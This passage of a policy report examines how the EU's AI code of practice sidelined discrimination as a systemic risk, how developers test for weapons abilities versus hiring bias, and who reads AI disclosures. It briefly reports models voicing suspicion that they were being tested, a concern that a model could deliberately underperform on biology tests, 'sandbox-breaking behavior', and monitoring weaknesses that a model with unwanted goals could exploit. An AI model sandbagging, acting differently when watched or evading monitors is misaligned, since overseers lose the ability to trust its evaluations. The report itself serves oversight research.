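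Those examples fit the invented hiring tool in the previous section almost exactly. Under the December draft, the developer whose model the vendor used would have had to treat discrimination as a systemic risk, and define and justify the level it considered unacceptable. The rejected applicant still would not have seen the employer's hiring figures, but the developer would have had to examine the model, which the vendor and the employers can't easily do.

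The drafters also explained in December how they had picked the five risks. Besides the conditions in the Act, they considered whether the harm would be fast, cascading or hard to reverse. They asked whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a developer could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to do so. Discrimination fits those practical criteria well but fits the speed criterion less well, because biased decisions usually accumulate slowly.

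### What changed in March

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved discrimination to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration", together with privacy, child sexual abuse material and threats to democratic processes. A signatory had to select one of these risks for further assessment only if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities and it was reasonably foreseeable that the model would pose it. The drafters also deleted their practical considerations, saying these could change over time and might depend on the company.

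Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues pointed out that the drafters had also made risk tiers, including the level a developer regards as unacceptable, mandatory only for the four listed risks. Outside assessors would review only the risks that the developer had selected, and the drafters did not ask them to look for risks the developer had missed.

The drafters gave two reasons in the draft. They had "sharpened" the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they thought other laws dealt better with the removed risks, which they still considered serious. Their examples were the EU's data protection law, its two laws on large online platforms, and the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, which impose duties on high-risk uses such as hiring.

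The chairs gave a third reason in an explainer on their website, according to *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter signed by CDT's European office, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others. The chairs argued for making compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories answered that all but one of those frameworks failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse content. They feared that the chairs were under heavy pressure to weaken the Code so that more companies would sign. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues similarly heard a workshop participant speak of reducing requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovations.

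The accounts of pressure come from opponents of the change. But a voluntary code needs companies to sign it, and they would be more willing to sign if its list of risks matched what they already tested for. A legislature writing a binding law has less reason to make that concession.

### Can wide use alone make a harm systemic?

Eight of the people who had negotiated the Act objected within two weeks. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the responsible Commission vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, they wrote that voluntary assessment of risks to fundamental rights "was never the intention" of their agreement. They came from four party groups in the Parliament and from the Spanish government's presidency of the EU Council. They argued that the drafters had confused the test for which models the rules cover with the test for which risks companies must assess. High-impact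 capabilities are one way for a model to come under the rules. Once it is covered, its developer must assess every systemic risk, including risks that are significant because of the model's reach.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticises the same step. A model that passes the threshold is likely to become the foundation for many applications, so CDT wanted the Code to consider the scale of its impact, whether or not a harm came from the model's newest abilities. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, including Laura Caroli, who had worked on the Act as a parliamentary staff member, agreed that large-scale adoption could be enough. They added that the legislators had taken Recital 110 almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for advanced AI under which companies should pay attention to bias and discrimination.

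The drafters have the stronger argument on the wording of Article 3(65). The definition first requires that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. It separately requires a significant impact, and reach is one of two possible reasons for that impact. Wide use therefore satisfies only one of the conditions. When the negotiators quoted the definition to show that reach was enough, they left out the clause about capabilities.

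The critics have a stronger argument about the meaning of "specific." If it means that only a frontier model can cause the harm, discrimination doesn't qualify, because much weaker software discriminates too. But help with weapons would eventually stop qualifying as well. Cheaper models later gain today's most advanced abilities, and the danger is then no longer specific to the models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Legislators can hardly have intended that. A looser reading, under which the harm must depend in some important way on what these models can do, avoids the problem and makes sense of Recital 110's reference to bias.

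Some discrimination could meet the looser test. CDT cites research in which larger language models were more prejudiced against African American English than smaller ones, even though they understood the dialect better. The models in that research are old, so it is weak evidence about current ones. A more general argument is that employers use a general-purpose model to rank thousands of applications because it can read and compare them well enough to be useful, so its capability leads to a use that spreads its bias. A drafter could reply that this reasoning makes nearly any harm from a good model "specific" to its capabilities, and that the word must exclude something.

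The drafters' reading is harder to defend when the Commission designates a model because of its reach. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave the example of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek says it trained with less computing power than the Act's threshold. If the Commission designated R1 because so many people used it, the drafters' reading would let DeepSeek disregard the harms of wide use unless they also arose from frontier capabilities. That result is odd because the rule lets the Commission act on a model's impact.

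Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The AI Office seems to have noticed the problem early, since it added a note to the December draft saying that providers inside and outside the Code must apply the term uniformly, and that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines. The dispute also matters for companies, because if the negotiators are right about the Act, a developer could follow the Code, never assess discrimination and still breach Article 55.

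### Whether other laws fill the gap

The drafters' appeal to other laws is reasonable in principle. Howell made a similar argument for regulating hiring through rules on the industries that use AI. CDT replies that most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to systems, while some of the bias is in the model.

The Act's rules on high-risk systems require the vendor of the hiring tool to manage risks that it can reduce through the design of its own product. CDT argues that redesigning the product is unlikely to remove bias that comes from another company's model. The vendor would at least want to know what the model's developer had found. The March draft left companies like the vendor responsible for managing bias without giving them the information they needed to do it. Developers had to document how they checked their training data for bias, but they had to share that information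 only with the authorities, on request, and not with companies building on the model.

The platform laws help even less. The Digital Services Act requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights, and the Digital Markets Act requires no such assessment. Neither law covers a company that sells access to its model but runs no large platform.

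### What the final Code requires

The final text has a firmer process than the March draft. Every signatory must assess four "specified" systemic risks, whatever it thinks of them:

- weapons: helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing accidents with such materials
- loss of control: humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably
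- cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at important decision-makers

The signatory must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. It compiles a list from five types of risk, one of which is risk to fundamental rights, and draws on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination and privacy. It then analyses each risk, and the possible sources it should consider include discriminatory bias and the number of users. Finally, it decides which risks are systemic, and those get the same treatment as the four, including scenarios of how the harm could happen, model evaluations and monitoring after release.

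"Optional" is therefore a little too strong for the final Code. A signatory has to consider discrimination but does not have to conclude that it is a systemic risk. The Code makes that conclusion hard to reach because one of the three "essential" characteristics of a systemic risk is being specific to high-impact capabilities, while growing with a model's reach is only a "contributing" characteristic. The drafters had kept their reading of Article 3(65) and built it into the procedure.

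The developer behind the hiring tool could put discrimination on its initial list, note that the vendor's customers had rejected 120,000 people, accept that the harm was large and spread through many companies, and then drop the risk because older software also discriminates. The Code does not obviously forbid this. The developer does not have to decide whether to keep weapons risks, because the drafters decided that in advance for every model.

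Reactions to the compromise differed. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act and signed the negotiators' letter, said the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomes the wider range of risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) is less positive, noting that the four specified risks barely refer to fundamental rights, although the description of manipulation mentions exploiting people based on protected characteristics.

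### How companies have used the process

Little public evidence from 2026 shows whether any signatory has used the process to identify discrimination as a systemic risk. The AI Office may know of cases that outsiders do not, because signatories must give it their full safety frameworks and it must keep confidential information to itself. The signatories and the Office were still discussing how to carry out particular measures at their fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

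The frameworks that companies publish are the best indirect evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that most of them concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, while a minority cover other areas such as unlawful discrimination at scale. Several developers updated their frameworks during 2025, adding sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment and autonomous replication. Manipulation and loss of control are on the Code's mandatory list. The report does not attribute the additions to the Code, and some frameworks come from companies that may not have signed it, but one would expect this pattern if companies write about the risks they have to assess.

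Companies can choose to include discrimination. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that lists "at-scale discrimination" as a hazard, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The same developer left out loss of control and automated AI research without giving a reason, and scored 10% on how well it justified its exclusions. A company that draws up its own list may neglect either present harms or catastrophic risks.

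### Why present harms lose their place

A list of mandatory risks has to be short, because a signatory must write scenarios, run evaluations and monitor its model for each one. Somebody must therefore rank the risks, and the order depends heavily on the measure. Discrimination would rank high on strength of evidence, as it did when Bommasani and colleagues sorted the risks of AI, and also on ease of testing. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) analysed 194,955 questions from public benchmarks, found almost none that tested for loss of control, and warned that a company could report many bias tests and leave entire categories of risk unexamined.

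Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment on the March draft, shows how ranking risks by evidence would have turned out. The company, which hosts AI models, accepted cyber offence as a concrete and measurable risk, but called loss of control closer to science fiction and wanted the drafters to move it, along with weapons and manipulation, to the optional list. Evidence about what AI models do has changed greatly since March 2025, so the comment is no longer a good guide to how serious those risks are. But it shows that the drafters could have shortened the mandatory list by removing loss of control, weapons and manipulation instead of discrimination.

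The drafters ranked risks by whether they were specific to the most advanced models. That is sensible for early warning, because it picks out dangers nobody has dealt with before. Present harms rank low almost by definition, since a harm people already suffer from ordinary software is rarely new to the most advanced models. California's committee reached the same result with its test of marginal risk, although SB 53 never mentioned fundamental rights and the AI Act does. The Act's broad definition of systemic risk did not keep discrimination mandatory once the drafters had to choose a few risks from it.

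Manipulation, which is partly a present harm, is the exception that stayed on the mandatory list in every draft. The drafters tied it to capability by describing it as a model's growing power to persuade. They could not easily describe biased hiring that way, because a hiring tool can discriminate even if it isn't very capable. To stay on a mandatory list, discrimination would need its own entry, with reach as the test for inclusion.

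## What developers test and what they publish

If a law listed discrimination separately from weapons, companies would have to publish the results of two tests that have little in common. They can test for weapons risks before releasing a model, but they need an employer's hiring records to test for discrimination.

### How a dangerous-capability test works

The developer first sets a threshold, a description of the ability that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, both defined in words. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose skills are the main limit on developing new weapons.

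Testers then need a task that calls for similar skills but harms no one. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November 2026, Anthropic had people work with the model and write reports, which graders scored. One scenario was about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the other was about rare earths. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026):

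- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A team of phage experts wrote the report with the best overall score.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, was 8.4 days.
- 13 of the 16 participants in the phage scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the other, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

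Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. It decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

The decision affects who can use the model and for what. Anthropic had already judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 abilities, and it released 5.2 in two forms, as it had 5.1. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which blocks most biology research requests and sends them to an older model (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research have to apply for it (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If the model had reached CB-2, Anthropic would presumably have had to add stronger protection or hold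 it back.

It is hard to tell how close the model came. The estimated work it saved was nearly double that of Opus 5.5, while feasibility stayed at 3 or below. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it, and doubts that this method will catch a dangerous jump in ability before it happens. The figures for working without the model are also only estimates by graders and participants. A second group doing the same task without the model would have given better evidence.

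People can also disagree about whether a numerical threshold has been met. Another of Anthropic's thresholds is met if AI has doubled the pace of the company's own AI research. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that it believed internal use of the model had not doubled that pace. Mowshowitz objects that the central estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so Anthropic could not rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because its policy also counts acceleration that the company expects from future models.

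A developer may also judge a test result inconclusive. When Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 could run online influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range associated with the company's harmful manipulation threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Those are fair reasons, but they also left the company with no test that could show whether the model had crossed the threshold.

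OpenAI rates models at two levels, High and Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate biology tests for each. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the company's decision to rate both new models High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI also ran biology tests that it calls exploratory. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one in which the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. For this test, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, presumably so that the model could not have seen the answers in training.

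All these tests rely on the model behaving the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about GPT-6.2's biology scores, since a model could deliberately do badly.

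Outside testers can find problems that a developer has missed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. One of its benchmarks tests whether a model will help someone evade screening, probably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused these requests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused them all. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would probably have had some protection anyway.

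### How to measure discrimination in hiring

The usual measure is the impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool or the employer selects, and the impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most-selected group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

The four-fifths rule is another name for the 80% rule, so it draws the line at a ratio of 0.8.

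Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an employer that uses the invented hiring tool, and the tool passes 300 men and 210 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70, which is below the 0.8 threshold. To reach 0.8, the tool would have had to pass 240 women, 30 more than it did.

The ratio means little without the number of applicants. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool passes 30 men and 21 women, the ratio is still 0.70, but a tool that treated both groups alike would produce a gap at least that wide by chance about one time in seven. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the same gap in pass rates would almost never arise by chance. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. The same tool rejects 70% of men and 79% of women, and dividing the men's rejection rate by the women's gives 0.89, which makes the gap look much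 smaller.

The company that trained the model behind the tool cannot calculate the ratio. It may see the text of the applications, but it does not reliably know the applicants' sex, and it does not know which score the employer requires or whom the employer selects. The required score alone can decide whether a tool passes the four-fifths rule. In this example, two employers get the same scores for the same applicants:

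| Score that the employer requires | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 points | 30% | 21% | 0.70 |
| 50 points | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |

The model behaves identically in both rows, yet one employer has a problem under the rule and the other doesn't.

A vendor with results from many customers is in a better position, but combining those results can mislead it. Suppose one employer selects half of its 100 male and 900 female applicants, and another selects a tenth of its 900 male and 100 female applicants. Each employer selects men and women at the same rate, but in the combined results 14% of the men and 46% of the women are selected. The ratio for men is therefore 0.30, and the tool appears to discriminate heavily against them. Combining results can also hide real discrimination at one employer.

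The employer knows who applied, what score it required and whom it selected, so it can work out the ratio if it has also recorded applicants' sex and ethnicity.

A developer can test the model's own tendencies. For example, it can send the model identical CVs under male and female names and compare the scores. This would show whether the name makes a difference, but it would miss a model that ignores names and marks people down for career breaks, which more women than men take. Developers more commonly publish results from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ. Testers describe a scene with two people from different groups and ask something the text leaves open, such as which of them is bad with computers. The right answer is that the text does not say. When the model picks a person anyway, the testers record whether its choice fits the stereotype. A poor BBQ result is a reason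 for caution about using the model in a hiring tool, but the test involves no applicants and can't produce a selection rate.

### What each test report needs to include

Both kinds of test need the same five facts in the published report, although the contents differ.

| What to publish | Test for weapons abilities | Measurement of hiring bias |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | The exact version, and which safeguards were on | The tool's version, the model it uses and the score the employer required |
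| Intended use | Who will get access and which requests the company blocks | Which jobs, and which stage of hiring |
| Test method | The task, the people involved, the scoring and the threshold | The groups, the number of applicants in each, the period and the selection rates |
| Known limits | Signs that the model recognised the test; results that rest on estimates | Small groups, missing data on sex or ethnicity, figures from several employers added together |
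| Outside involvement | Who tested, which version, for how long, and what the developer then changed | Who calculated the ratio, and from whose records |

The row on model identity matters because the tested version can differ from the released one. According to Mowshowitz, METR, an independent evaluator, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A reader who did not know this could take METR's findings as a description of the product on sale. SecureBio's report is a good example for the last row because it gives the dates of access, the versions and the change that OpenAI made.

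A legislature could therefore write one form for both tests. The developer would fill it in before release, and the employer would fill it in once enough people had applied to make the ratio meaningful. The developer could also report a test with paired CVs on the form, which would help the vendor choose a model and the employer understand a bad ratio later.

### What developers published about present harms

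Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, such as academic researchers. The study, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers seven social impacts:

- bias and stereotypes
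- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each impact. A report with no evaluation got 0, and one with a vague statement, such as an admission that the model can be biased, got 1. A report with a concrete result but little about the method got 2, and one with enough detail for a reader to properly understand the test got 3. The researchers adjusted the scale for environmental and financial costs, where developers report resources used instead of benchmark results.

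Developers scored 0.77 on average and third parties 2.64. The gap remained on all seven impacts after controlling for the type of organisation, the year and whether the model's weights were public. Among reports published at release, academic developers averaged 0.77, companies and non-profits 0.56, and governments 0.36. Only 15 of the 186 reports mentioned the people who label data and moderate content. Google had the best average of the 16 developers compared directly, at 1.30, and it scored 2.0 for bias, compared with 0.27 for Mistral.

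The difference between 0.77 and 2.64 probably exaggerates how much more open third parties are. Reuel and colleagues found the third-party papers by searching for work on each of the seven topics, so a paper on bias was included because it studied bias. A developer's report was included because the developer had released a model, and it scored 0 on every topic it didn't cover. The developers' low score still matters because many buyers rely on these reports instead of running their own tests.

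Bias reporting declined for part of the period. The quarterly averages, weighted by number of models, fell from about 0.9 for the 56 models released between July 2023 and June 2024 to about 0.36 for the 77 released in the following year. Some of that drop could come from a change in which companies were releasing models, but the researchers also found declines within individual companies. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its models up to Llama 2 but mentioned them only vaguely in its latest release. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

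In the last quarter studied, July to September 2025, the average for bias rose to 1.09, the highest since early 2023. Only 11 models came out in that quarter, so a few detailed reports could account for the rise. Reporting on environmental costs did not recover and stood at 0.18.

The researchers also interviewed ten people involved in developing, evaluating or governing models, for 45 to 90 minutes each. One interviewee at a for-profit developer said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the political climate led the company to downplay it. Another said that no evaluations existed for bias because it depends so heavily on context. Several said that sensitive content got far more attention, partly because it is easier to define and partly because a chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses its maker. One said that companies reported nothing about their environmental impact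 because they did not want to look bad.

The interviewee who had talked about downplaying bias also said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Ten interviews are too few to show how common that attitude is, but it fits the pattern in the scores. It also suggests that SB 53 may lead large developers to report more on catastrophic risk without improving their reporting on bias.

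The study by Reuel and colleagues can't show whether catastrophic-risk testing has pushed bias out of the reports. It left out joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR because these covered areas outside the seven impacts, such as biosecurity. Without scores for weapons testing in the same reports, nobody can tell whether that testing grew as bias reporting shrank, or whether a company that cut its bias reporting would otherwise have kept it. The interviews point to politics, reputation and a lack of good methods as the causes. The scores also measure only how much detail a report gives, so a thorough account of a badly designed bias test could get a 3.

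### What transparency scores hide

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers began in 2023, rates developers on 100 indicators, from training data to how people use a model. Developers supply some of the information themselves. The California report cited the index's 2024 scores. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before, but the two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers had added new indicators on data and usage. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

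Although the index is a good guide to overall openness, it is a poor guide to fairness because, as Reuel and colleagues point out, it covers risk testing only in broad terms. For example, it checks whether a developer reports any evaluation of unintentional harm, and a developer could satisfy that indicator without testing for bias.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scores bias as its own topic. It used three language models to judge, by majority vote, how completely 50 models' public documents covered each topic, for less than $3 in total. Out of a possible 100 points, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is worth 5, cyber risk 5, harmful manipulation 4, and fairness and bias 3. A company that published nothing on bias could therefore score 97. Anyone who combines both goals in one score has to choose such weights, as the drafters in Brussels had to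 choose which risks to make mandatory, and a reader who sees only the total won't see the weights.

### Fairness and catastrophic risk in two system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards two days apart in September 2026, Anthropic for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra. Both companies have since released newer models, but these cards make a fair comparison because they appeared under the same laws.

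Anthropic gives about 16 pages to its chemical and biological tests, which include exercises with people and automated tests, sorted by threshold. BBQ gets about three pages, in a separate chapter on safeguards that also covers political even-handedness and elections. The assessment of the model's own welfare takes up 27 pages, so length is only a rough guide to what the law requires. In the opening summary, Anthropic states its judgement on CB-1 and CB-2, admits some uncertainty, and names the safeguards it chose as a result. The summary mentions bias only as one area in a set of safety tests with mixed results, and gives no figure or threshold for it.

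Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the thresholds for weapons, is meant for catastrophic risks, so a bad result on the bias benchmark BBQ would not trigger it. Anthropic has one compliance framework for both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. A single process can serve two sets of requirements when both mainly concern large-scale risks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 70 pages before its assessment of dangerous capabilities. About 50 of them cover alignment (whether the model does what its users and developers intend) and how well people can monitor its reasoning. No heading in the 70 pages mentions bias, fairness or discrimination, though a bias test could appear under a broader heading or later in the card.

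Both companies tested for some present harms. Anthropic tested how its model handles child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. OpenAI tested its model's responses to users under 18 and to simulated users in mental health conversations. A company's chatbot can cause these harms to its own users, and the company can be sued over them, as OpenAI was after Adam Raine's death. But a vendor choosing between the two models for a hiring tool would find a general bias benchmark from Anthropic and no section on bias in OpenAI's safety chapters, and it would still have to test both models on CVs itself.

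## Who reads the disclosures and what each group needs

Full bias tests in Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards would have helped the hiring vendor only if someone there had read them and could have chosen a different model as a result. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil examined this problem in 18 policies that require organisations to publish facts about themselves, such as company accounts, nutrition labels and school report cards. Some clearly worked and others were costly failures. The ones that worked gave people facts they wanted, at a time and place and in a form that let them act.

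### How publishing a fact is supposed to change a company

Fung and colleagues describe disclosure as an "action cycle". A law requires a company to publish information. A reader notices it, understands it and uses it in a decision, for example by shopping elsewhere. The company then sees how its customers respond and improves its product to win them back.

Restaurant grades in Los Angeles County changed the behavior of both diners and restaurants, according to *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004). A rule the county adopted in 1997 requires restaurants to display an inspector's grade of A, B or C in the window. Restaurants with high grades then earned more, and those with a C earned less. Kitchens became cleaner, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. Diners see the grade before they go in, when they can still choose another restaurant.

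Disclosure of medical errors failed, although far more was at stake. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that hospital errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 Americans a year, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. Some states required hospitals to disclose errors, but surveys suggest that most patients ignore hospital report cards and ask their doctors and families instead.

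The cycle can break at several points:

- The company does not produce the fact, or gets it wrong. Many medical errors happen when few people are present, and even the doctor may not know of one.
- The reader cannot find it. Some records of disciplinary action against doctors lay scattered in county courthouses.
- The reader does not know what to do with it. In 2002 the US government began to publish a colour-coded level of terrorist threat, and when the level rose, millions of people had no idea how to protect themselves.
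- The reader has no real choice. Patients often go to hospital without having planned to, and their insurance limits where they can go.
- The company responds in the wrong way. When US factories had to report their releases of toxic chemicals, some may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were perhaps more toxic.

A job applicant is much more like the patient than the diner, because she applies where there is a suitable job and can't easily switch to an employer with a better impact ratio. For officials who worry about weapons, the terrorist alerts are the more relevant failure, because a warning that a model has become dangerous is of little use to an office with no plan for responding.

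Graham's *Disclosure Dilemmas* (2023) applies these lessons to AI and warns that disclosure rules can take years or decades to work. The US laws of 1933 and 1934 on company accounts did not at first require a standard format, and they left out railways and banks. They improved because accountants, auditors and rating agencies gained an interest in them and Congress tightened them after successive crises. That is a reason for patience with young AI laws, but Fung and colleagues found that disclosure rules weaken over time more often than they improve, and that the rules that improved had strong groups speaking for the readers.

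### Six groups of readers

Many readers of AI disclosures are officials, lawyers or companies, who respond to bad news by issuing an order, suing or cancelling a contract. What each group needs depends on which of these actions it can take.

| Reader | Question | Unit of information | Level of detail | Timing | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency and security officials | Could this model help cause mass deaths, and would its safeguards hold? | The model, including versions that only the developer uses | Full test results and safeguards, in confidence | Before release, then regularly and after big changes | Prepare a response, alert other agencies, press the developer for fixes |
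| Attorneys general and consumer agencies | Did the company break the law or mislead people? | The system or model, and what the company said about it | Complete documents, and internal records to compare them with | After a complaint or an incident | Investigate, sue, settle |
| Civil rights enforcers and lawyers | Does this employer's tool turn away one group more often, and can the employer justify it? | The system as one employer uses it, then single decisions | Selection rates, applicant numbers, the required score | Before the deadline for a claim | Demand records, file a complaint, sue |
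| Deployers, such as employers | Does this product suit our use, and what must we test ourselves? | The model and the system built on it | Results by group, known limits, forbidden uses | Before buying, and at each update | Choose another product, change the required score, stop using the tool |
| Rejected applicants and other affected people | Did software decide about me, and did it treat me fairly? | The single decision, with the system's rates for comparison | A few plain sentences | Before applying, and again with the decision | Ask for human review where the law offers it, complain, see a lawyer |
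| Independent researchers and journalists | Are the claims true, and what is the pattern across companies? | Many models and systems | Methods, and data in a common format | At any time, with old versions still online | Check, compare, publish |

Emergency officials and rejected applicants have no needs in common in this table. Deployers are closer to officials because both want the model tested before anyone relies on it. One system card could serve both groups if it covered bias as well as weapons. Researchers need some of the information listed for every other group, so they gain the most from a common format.

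### What officials need to know about models inside companies

Large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries on internal use every three months. But Charnock and colleagues pointed out in April 2026 that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code specifies which facts about internal use a company should disclose, and they proposed a list.

A report published at release comes too late for this reader. Developers use their most capable models to write code, generate training data and test other models, sometimes well before the public gets access. A model that had unwanted goals, or that an attacker had tampered with, could put weaknesses into the company's software or corrupt the data that trains its successor. Charnock and colleagues therefore define an internally deployed model as one that does tasks that shape the company's research or core systems,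 whether or not customers can also use it.

They sort the questions for developers into four categories:

- capabilities, such as how the internal models score on tests of AI research skills and what share of the company's internal computing they use
- usage, such as what the models work on and whether they run for minutes or for days without human steering
- safety mitigations, such as how the company monitors the models and whether it has tried to fool its own monitors
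- governance, such as which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how staff report problems

Because answering everything would be a burden, Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions for companies to answer first. How much more capable are the company's internal models than its public ones? What safeguards apply to the internal models? Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees one? What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how? An official could act on the answers, for example by calling the company if the share of changes reviewed by human experts fell from 90% in spring to 20% in autumn.

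They want developers to report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. A fixed date is easier to enforce, while a trigger can catch a sudden jump in ability, but only if the company notices the change and admits that it is significant. They cite a suggestion that a developer report whenever something invalidates its last published argument that its internal use is safe. They concede that such changes may come so often that companies rush their reports.

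Charnock and colleagues would have companies publish a general summary and give the sensitive parts only to regulators or trusted evaluators. They would keep several things private:

- exact figures on computing, which would reveal strategy and could push competitors to speed up their own automated research
- which parts of the training process the models work on, and with how much freedom
- the details of monitoring systems and the weaknesses that stress tests have found, because an attacker, or a model with unwanted goals, could use them to avoid detection
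- which employees have access

Companies could publish more about how they train a model to behave well, since those methods generally don't show anyone how to get past a safeguard.

This scheme gives officials much better information than SB 53 guarantees them, but they would still have to take it on trust. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check. They think the incentive to mislead is weak because companies must also publish their safety frameworks, which regulators can later use as evidence against them. That seems optimistic, since a written record exposes a false claim only when someone has other evidence to compare it with. Their examples of outside access are more convincing. A staff member of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In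 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

Almost nothing on the list would help a rejected applicant. The closest item is a question about whether a company bars its models from accessing customer data without supervision, which is also relevant to privacy.

### What New York City requires of employers

Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of hiring software, and New York was the first city in the world to demand them. The city enacted it in late 2021 and, after two delays, put it into effect in July 2023. It covers software that employers or employment agencies use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city, but only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules that is the case when an employer does one of the following:

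- relies on the software's score or ranking alone
- gives it more weight than any other factor
- uses it to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had reached

An employer that uses a tool covered by New York City's AI hiring law must hire an independent auditor every year to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses. The fine is up to $1,500 per violation per day.

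Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer may post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might then lose a discrimination case under other laws. The city expected applicants to use the published figures to avoid biased employers, and employers to choose fairer tools to avoid lawsuits.

The rules also make the figures less useful for tools that give scores. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the sample's median, whatever score the employer requires. The invented tool in the previous section had a ratio of 0.90 at a required score of 50 and 0.70 at 70. Its median score is between 50 and 70 but much closer to 50, so an employer that required 70 could publish a ratio well above the 0.70 its own applicants face.

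### The search for the audit reports

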